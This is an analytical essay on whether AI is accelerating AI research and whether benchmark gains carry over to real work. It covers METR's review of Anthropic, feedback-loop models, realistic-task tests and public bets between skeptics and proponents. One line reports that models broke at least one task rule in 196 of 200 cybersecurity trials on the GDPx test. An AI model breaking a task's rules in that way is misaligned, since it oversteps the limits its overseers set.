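Suppose a project takes 20 working days, of which the researcher spends 8 writing code, 10 waiting for experiments to run and 2 studying the results. An AI system that doubles her coding speed saves 4 days, so she works only 1.25 times as fast. If the system wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 12 days, an uplift of 1.67. In general,

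uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ s),

where c is the share of the time that goes on coding and s is how many times faster coding becomes. She could start a second project while the first experiment runs, but that would need chips too, and if all her colleagues did the same, the queue for chips would get longer. Checking can also become the slow step. At Anthropic, human review of code already has, according to The Decoder.

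The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. Because code now takes little effort to produce, they may instead use it to test an experiment thoroughly before running it, or to reduce the number of chips the experiment needs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, each researcher's output has more than doubled.

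For example, if researchers still spend 40% of their time on coding, a common economic assumption makes their output grow by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3, whereas the formula above gives 1.5. If the code is of low enough quality that the eightfold increase is worth only a threefold one, the factor falls from 2.3 to 1.6. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

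### Trials and surveys

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds developers up is a trial in which they do some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without it. METR ran such trials, but they have become hard to interpret. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that developers were reluctant to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

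Asking people is easier but less reliable. In informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said in October that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave the answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

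METR (2026) found a more basic fault in Anthropic's earlier surveys when it reviewed the company's February risk report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value AI lets them produce. This is a better question than how much faster they work, since they may be producing more of something nobody needs. METR also asked for estimates for March 2027, which it can compare with what people report then.

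### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR could avoid some of these problems at Anthropic by looking at the company's progress as a whole. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees, according to the extracts thezvi quotes. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

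The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, this version has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which also uses non-public evidence, is a speedup of about 2 times (plausible range 1.3 to 3) relative to March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The faster pace alone is not enough to establish its cause. METR is confident that training compute kept growing at a steady rate, which should produce steady progress, not acceleration. It is much less sure of its estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The economists Imas and Garicano, who point to faster growth in spending and other inputs, could also be partly right. Anthropic could have expanded its staff or its computing for experiments without training compute growing any faster.

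The timing also makes the cause harder to identify. METR believes that other factors played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's share of the speedup has grown since. The start of the speedup therefore doesn't mark when AI began to matter, and attributing the speedup to AI depends on evidence about the later months, much of which outsiders can't see.

METR gives further reasons why it could be wrong, reported in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The index favours tasks that a computer can check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second point could matter a lot. If an index rises 19 points in a year after rising 10 the year before, it is growing 1.9 times as fast, but if the earlier rise would normally have been 13, the ratio is less than 1.5. METR could also have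 underestimated the speedup, because it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say where those conclusions depended on missing evidence.

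Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

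thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be so, but METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Members of METR's team disagreed among themselves. The estimate of 2 is therefore the judgment of well-informed people, and outsiders can reproduce only the part that rests on the index.

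### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been more cautious a few months earlier. In its August risk report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026), though it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. In September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document of test results released with a new model), according to thezvi.

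These statements conflict with METR's less than they seem to. Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to research without it, while METR's figure of 2 compares this year's progress with earlier progress. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast. That multiple would be slightly higher if AI already helped a little before October 2025, but it could still be under 2.

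Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models.

How much AI speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. Suppose the index measured shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before. Research would then be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach 1.8, AI would also have to help a good deal with the work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the speedup comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than working on its own.

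Extrapolating the index is riskier still. A straight line from February through August reaches 50% in early 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% in February 2027. Neither projection allows for the last tasks being much harder to hand over than the first.

### Why public models may show no acceleration

Judging only by released models, one can reasonably doubt that anything changed in 2026, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put even Mythos on the trend line of Epoch's public index. He thought at the time that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

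Delays in releasing models can hide an acceleration, but only if the delays get longer. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1 point a month until October 2025 and by 2 points a month after that, gaining 24 points over the next year. If the public always gets models three months late, it sees a gain of 21 points that year, compared with 12 the year before. If the delay grows from three months to six during the year, the public sees a gain of only 15 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 reported in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9.

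Anthropic's index also probably uses more benchmarks than Epoch's, many of them internal. It tracks one company, while the trend on Epoch's index follows the best model from any company. A company that starts behind its rivals and overtakes them improves faster than the frontier. This could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case other developers may not have sped up.

Even if public data showed that AI progress had sped up, that would not prove that AI caused it. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, but Epoch attributed this to reasoning models. People developed the first reasoning models when AI could still do little research.

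### Research by agents working alone

In a statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The test METR used for its expenditure horizon, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of what agents can contribute without people. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. Even unoriginal ideas can be valuable here, since human contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent that cheaply tests and discards such ideas could speed up research without having any good ideas of its own, if there are enough chips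 to test them all.

### Whether the loop would sustain itself

A constant uplift of 1.8 raises the pace of progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to produce enough further improvement to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues model when this would happen, and Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss the paper in METR's *Notes*.

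The idea is easiest to see with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI becomes twice as good at research, and the extra research effort makes it better by a further r doublings. Those add more effort, which yields r² doublings, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the initial doubling leads to two doublings in total, including the first, and if r is 0.8, it leads to five. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without bound, and improvement continues until the algorithms approach a physical or mathematical limit.

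The need for experiments can weaken the loop considerably. If research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, doubling the labour alone multiplies effective research effort by only √2, which halves r. Halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 would turn a self-sustaining loop into one that stops after two and a half doublings. METR's tentative finding of no major bottleneck over the next 12 months is some evidence against such a limit, but outsiders can't check the analysis.

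METR's estimate of the present speedup does not determine r, because an uplift of 1.8 could come from a weak feedback loop near its end or a strong one near its start. Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 require something close to the strong loop, but Naam thinks OpenAI's and Google's internal task data look more like slow growth.

### Measurements that would settle it

Companies could measure how much AI speeds up their research without asking anyone to give it up. When a new internal model is ready, they could give it to a random half of their research teams and make the other half wait four weeks. The difference in output would show how much one generation of AI adds. If three generations each added 20%, teams would become about 1.7 times as productive. The comparison would probably understate the effect because teams share code and ideas.

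An AI company could help show whether it is progressing faster as a whole by publishing, every quarter, the compute it needs to reach a fixed perplexity on a secret text, along with its staff numbers and the compute it uses for experiments. If the compute needed began to fall faster while staff and experiment compute grew at their old rates, AI would be the most likely cause. Reinforcement learning would need a similar series, with a fixed target and tasks hard enough not to saturate.

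A self-sustaining loop should make uplift rise each quarter even if staff and chips grow no faster than before. If Anthropic's pace at the end of 2027 is still about twice its old pace, the loop is probably weak. A pace three or four times the old one, without a matching rise in other inputs, would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, but the same measurements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be more informative because they would show how much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

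## Whether gains on tests appear in real work

Few people on either side think AI performs as well at work as it does on tests. For forecasts, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. Suppose agents in real companies can complete tasks only a tenth as long as the ones they complete in a test suite. If that ratio stays the same, the transfer claim can still hold. Real task length doubles as fast as test task length, and companies get each level of performance 3.3 doublings later, which is about 13 months at four months per doubling. If the ratio keeps falling, the transfer claim fails, because real task length grows more slowly and forecasts based on the chart will overestimate real task length by more each year.

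### Do the tests resemble jobs?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences for construct validity, or whether they measure what they are meant to. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but lacked a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16% used statistical methods to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. These faults make scores harder to interpret, but we can't infer from them whether scores are too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues say developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications, which is one reason to expect scores to be too high.

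METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from jobs. In the list of differences that Witkin quotes, a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require the careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that workers are sometimes unsure what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that real tasks, even in software, often depend on context that METR's tasks do not require.

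All this suggests that agents will do worse at work than on METR's chart, but not necessarily that they will improve more slowly. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share the awkward features of real work. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, messiness hinders AI more than it hinders people, but AI has improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on neat ones. This is consistent with a constant lag on messy tasks. However, a computer had to be able to score even the messiest tasks, so the comparison covers only some of the differences between tests and jobs.

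For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR later asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes to their software and say whether they would accept them. Maintainers are strict and not always consistent, and these four accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI by 68%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

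Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the SWE-bench tests. Some failed to fix the fault or broke other code, and others were badly written. On average, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. They also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which suggests the gap is widening, although METR considers this trend much less certain than the size of the gap. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. An agent that could do the same would probably get more of its changes accepted.

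### Performance on realistic tasks

Other researchers have built tests out of real jobs. On these tests, AI systems range from nearly matching professionals to failing almost completely, depending mainly on how much of the job the test includes.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) gives the most favourable picture. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, based on their own work in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. By December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. But the tasks came with clear instructions and the relevant files, and the model had to produce a document in one go. In real work, finding out what the client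 wants and which of several thousand files matter is often the harder part of the job.

For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent tested in October 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of projects. It often produced poor work, left parts out or delivered files that would not open. Many of the projects involved sound, video and three-dimensional models, which agents handled badly at the time, so the score is a better guide to their performance on freelance work than on office work.

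A newer test covers more office work and includes the models of autumn 2026. SemiAnalysis published GDPx on 2 November, with tasks from 11 fields including finance, law, chip design and software engineering. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, agents had up to eight hours per task and worked in realistic settings. In finance, for example, they had to find the information they needed among thousands of files. The best three results were:

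| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate. It excludes the cost of checking which tasks succeeded, which could easily be the larger expense because about nine in ten attempts fail. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

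These scores probably understate what the models can do. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra comes first outside the three fields where the filters operated. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a reason to pick tasks that models fail. The eight-hour limit applies to the agent's running time, not the time a person would need, so 12% on GDPx can't be compared with a point on METR's chart. Most importantly for the transfer claim, there is no earlier edition to compare with. SemiAnalysis plans to update the results every three to six months, and the next few rounds will provide more evidence about transfer than the first.

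Unlike these tests, KellyBench measures how well models act repeatedly while the world changes. General Reasoning, a London start-up, gave eight models detailed statistics and had them bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League, without internet access. Jacobs reports in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* that every model lost money on average over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, losing 11% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 34% on one attempt and went bust on another.

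The test's name refers to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to bet:

stake = p − (1 − p) ÷ b,

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each pound if the bet wins. If b is 2 and the true chance is 36%, the right stake is 4% of the money available. A bettor who thinks the chance is 41% will stake 11.5%. Small errors in judging probabilities therefore lead to large errors in betting, and these compound over a season.

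Losing to a bookmaker is not strong evidence of incompetence, because the odds include the bookmaker's margin and most people lose too. The models as a group also did worse than human bettors, which is more telling. But three attempts per model are very few when a single model's results vary this much, and nobody outside the company had reviewed the paper when Jacobs wrote about it. The models tested also date from early 2026.

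### Effects on workers

An agent that fails most tasks on its own may still help a person who can correct it, or it may waste that person's time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's best-known experiment, found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

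At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tests. Some arithmetic shows how a model that good can slow people down. Suppose a developer spends 45 minutes instructing an AI system and checking its work on a two-hour task, and does the task by hand if it fails. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the average task takes

45 + 0.7 × 120 = 129 minutes,

which is longer than doing without it. At 50% success the average falls to 105 minutes. A fairly modest improvement in the model can thus turn a loss into a gain, so the 2025 result was never a good guide to later models.

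METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggests that AI now speeds developers up, but doesn't establish it. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The true speedup was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most.

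Surveys at OpenAI support the same conclusion for much newer models. In an informal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In another survey, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without. But nobody had to make the trade, and people can badly misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

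Only one of these experiments was designed to connect workers' speed to progress in models. Ali Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete professional tasks with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Zvi reports in *AI #151* that each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by 8%. At that rate, people's speed would double in a little over eight years, while METR's time horizon has lately doubled in about four months.

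The two rates aren't directly comparable, because METR measures the longest tasks an AI system can do alone, while Merali measured how quickly people finish tasks of a fixed length with its help. Once a model can do most of a task, improving the model saves little more time, because the person still has to read the result and decide what to do with it. Merali's figure is therefore consistent with METR's, and shows that the length of tasks AI can do alone can grow quickly while productivity grows slowly, as long as people stay involved at every step. The productivity gains were also smaller on tasks where the model had to use tools, which agents have since become much better at.

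Merali projects that better models could raise American productivity by about 20% over the next decade:

20% of tasks × 57% labour share of costs × 175% productivity growth ≈ 20%.

Zvi objects that each of these numbers may be far too low for a decade of progress. He argues that AI will soon apply to more than a fifth of tasks, that it can replace costs other than labour, and that firms will do more of whatever becomes cheap. He adds that some tasks will need no person at all, as has happened with arithmetic, and that extrapolating from the time a human worker saves makes little sense for those tasks. These are good objections to the projection, but the first and last depend on agents being reliable enough to work alone, which GDPx and the *Remote Labor Index* give reason to doubt at present.

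### Firms and the economy

Working faster does not always produce more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared how much code developers write with how much software is released. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

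If activity grew 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, then releases grew roughly as the fourth root of activity. One explanation is that writing code is a small part of producing software compared with design, testing and agreeing on what to build. Another is that much of the extra code is of little use. The finding about downloads is weaker evidence than it looks that gains on tests don't carry over to real work. People have limited time to try new software, so ten good programs may share the downloads that would have gone to five, and programs that firms write for their own staff don't appear in download figures.

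Surveys of firms show the use of AI spreading faster than profit from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This measure is crude, since a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% of profit to 5% would count the same in both years. Companies may also pass the gains to customers as lower prices because of competition, so AI could be very productive without increasing profits. Still, if agents were replacing large amounts of paid work, the share of companies reporting an effect would probably have risen.

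Smaller firms are much further behind. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses of all sizes whether they use AI. The share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of firms would use AI by about 2031. A firm that sometimes asks a chatbot to write an email counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents, so the figure could rise slowly while heavy use rises fast.

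Either weak AI or slow adoption could explain these figures. If diffusion takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, profits would be flat today even if AI could already do the work well. Some of the delay has little to do with ability. Zvi passes on Seb Krier's argument that firms hold back useful agents because they are liable for the failures but don't capture most of the benefits. Testing whether ability itself transfers to real work requires a place where skilled people adopt every new model immediately and have no customers to worry about. The AI companies' own research departments come closest.

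### Naam's case for a widening lag

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from two of those departments to estimate the length of real research task that agents complete with 80% success. His November 2026 calculation put it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into METR's time horizon are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. The curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high. Naam also argues that the gap widened between June and October because OpenAI's figure grew slowly.

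A 33-fold gap would mean only a modest delay if it stayed constant, because it amounts to five doublings, or under two years at the 4.3 months per doubling that Epoch's index implies. Naam accepts this logic, noting that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His conclusion that AI is improving much more slowly than forecast therefore depends on the gap widening.

Whether the numbers can be compared at all depends on how each side collected them.

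| | METR's chart | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, mostly software | Whatever researchers choose to hand over |
| Task length | Time taken by skilled people, or an estimate | An estimate of the human effort required |
| Success | Automatic scoring | An AI classifier's judgment of the outcome |
| Human help | None | None in the November figures |

OpenAI's September and November success rates are barely comparable because they treat human help differently. The first set, published in September, counted tasks in which a researcher had stepped in, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. The November figures cover only work completed without intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A chart combining the two sets would show a slowdown,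 but part of it would come from the change in definition.

The success rates are less comparable. In September OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine, and nobody knows whether those went better or worse than the rest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers told the company that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. If the classifier misses some of these mistakes, the true rates are lower and Naam's gap is too small.

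The biggest problem is how task length is measured, and it weakens Naam's argument. METR's times come from people who know the field but usually not the particular code. An expert in the exact area can be much faster, up to ten times by an estimate Naam himself mentions. If OpenAI's effort estimates reflect its own researchers' speed, a task that counts as 160 minutes on METR's chart might count as 16 minutes at OpenAI. In the extreme case, this would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. The true correction is probably smaller, but a good part of the gap likely comes from measuring task length differently.

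### Constant or widening?

Errors of this kind matter much less for growth, as long as they stay the same over time. Google has published figures for only one period, so the evidence on growth comes entirely from OpenAI. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's unaided success rates for March and October (23% and 46% on tasks of two to four hours, 13% and 35% on tasks of four to eight), with each band represented by its geometric middle, gives two very different rates of growth:

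| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real tasks that AI can complete 50% of the time grew nearly as fast as task length on METR's chart, which has lately doubled every 3.6 months. The gap between the two would have widened by a factor of about 1.5 over the seven months, well within the uncertainty of both series. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks hardly grew, while Epoch's index implies that it should have tripled. Naam uses the 80% figure, and on this calculation he is right about it.

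The two rates differ because the curve of success against task length became flatter. In March, each doubling of task length halved the agents' odds of success. By October, each doubling cut them by only 37%. The agents had become much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. On METR's chart, the horizons at both success rates have grown at a similar pace, so the flattening at OpenAI, if real, is one way that work differs from tests. Marcus's complaint about the 50% success rate would then also apply to estimates of growth.

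But the 80% result is fragile because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of two hours or more down to 16 minutes. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% figure would have been 24 minutes, and its doubling time under eight months instead of 19. Naam had OpenAI's fuller charts, so his estimate should be more reliable, but he also measured growth over only four months.

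Changes in what researchers delegate could distort the trend in either direction. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of everything else. If monitoring rises from 10% to 30% of their tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers instead give better agents harder problems of the same length, the figures will understate the improvement. Success rates for a fixed set of tasks would remove this problem, but OpenAI has not published them.

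The data therefore support a large lag, though part of it comes from the units used. The lag has stayed roughly constant when the standard is success half the time. When the standard is dependable success, the data suggest that the lag is widening but don't establish it. The maintainers' reviews of AI-written code point the same way, and their evidence on the trend is similarly weak. All of this evidence comes from software and AI research, where gains on tests should carry over to real work most easily. METR's first results on work that calls for judgment were poor, according to Newsroom America.

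How soon agents will be useful for long tasks depends heavily on the success rate an employer needs. Going from 16 minutes to a month of work at 80% success takes a little over nine doublings. Agents will get there in early 2030 if their performance on real tasks keeps pace with Epoch's index, but not until about 2041 if the length of task they can complete at 80% success keeps doubling only every 19 months. A company that can cheaply check the results and try again may be satisfied with 50%, and for it the charts are a better guide than Naam suggests.

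## Public bets between skeptics and proponents

Naam and his critics can argue about the right success rate indefinitely, because neither side has to name a date by which it would admit to being wrong. A bet forces both sides to name a date, a criterion and a price. The price also gives a rough idea of how confident each side must be. A bettor who values money the same whatever happens should accept only if the chance of winning is above

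break-even probability = own stake ÷ (own stake + other side's stake).

A bet at favorable odds can be worth taking even if the chance of winning is well below half, so a bettor may expect to lose. In 2022, the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu staked $500 against $1,500 that AI would miss a set of milestones by 2030, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose.

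### Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet that Marcus and Brundage published in December 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000), while Marcus needs only about 9%. Marcus's acceptance of the bet reveals very little about his beliefs, and the two men added a note advising readers not to infer them from the odds.

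Both also pledged to donate their own stake whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and the result decides only who chooses the charity. If he would have given that money to his favourite charity anyway, the 91% still holds, because that charity gets $2,000 more if he wins and $20,000 less if he loses. If he likes Marcus's choice almost as much, he risks little except his reputation.

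A panel that both men accept will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it yet. The panel may allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems.

Four of the tasks are things one might expect of an ordinary adult:

- **Follow a new film.** The system has to explain the plot and characters without inventing anything, and know when to laugh. Reviews can't help it, so the judges will need recent releases and some way to test a sense of humour.
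- **Answer questions about a new novel.** This looks easier, since the material is text and current models can take in a whole book at once. The questions must go beyond what the text literally says.
- **Write short biographies and obituaries** to the standard of the New York Times, with no obvious inventions. Marcus was still naming invented facts as a weakness of AI in September 2026.
- **Learn almost any new video game** within hours and solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence here, but those games are small grids of coloured cells. The author of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave only an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old.

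One of the two tasks that require professional skill is writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave AI an 85% chance of doing this by the end of 2027. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, but a brief may be easier than those tasks, and a simple program can check that each cited case exists.

The other is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, reliably, from a plain-language description. Agents have already written a C compiler, so length is probably not the obstacle. If each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, a 10,000-line program is bug-free only 37% of the time. Professional programmers would often fail this test too, and the result depends heavily on how literally the judges read "bug-free".

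The last four tasks are at the limit of what the best people can do. Of these, AI seems closest to converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof already exists in Lean, and Astra helped formalise OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Marcus and Brundage made this task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, but a system must still convert all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would convert all 20 only 36% of the time.

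The other three are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, all produced with little or no human involvement. Ren and Khoja gave a 70% chance that by early 2028 AI could write a film script comparable to that of a big-budget studio film, which is a lower standard than an Oscar. The Riemann proof is the nearest thing to a Nobel-calibre discovery, but Alpöge may have been more involved in it than the terms allow.

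Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of the three hardest even if it does all the others. Suppose AI has a 95% chance on each of the seven easier tasks and a 50% chance on each of the three hardest. If the results are independent, he wins 74% of the time. They are probably not independent, since one very capable system might do everything. But putting his chance of winning at 91% still requires great confidence about tasks on which there is hardly any evidence. Forecasters on Metaculus favoured Marcus by 83% to 17% in January 2025, and Marcus thought in September 2026 that Astra could do one or two of the ten.

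Both men agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failure by the bet's deadline would be weaker evidence against it, because AI could still succeed on eight in 2029.

### Bets on test results

Barnett and Besiroglu offered a bet in 2022 in reply to a forum post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and bet that at most one would occur by the deadline. Five concerned benchmarks, the Mathematical Olympiad or the scale of a training run. The other two were a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. They offered even odds for a deadline at the start of 2026 and 3 to 1 in their own favour for 2030, and one person accepted each bet.

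Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. In a retrospective, Barnett was shocked at how poorly he had chosen the milestones, though he still thought he was right about the one involving dishes. The computing used for training was doubling every six months, so it would have passed his threshold in time. He had trusted descriptions of the MATH benchmark as very hard, but when he finally read the problems, he judged that about 80% needed no real insight.

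So Barnett conceded partly because the tests were easier than he had supposed. He had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. Even so, he moved his median date for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047.

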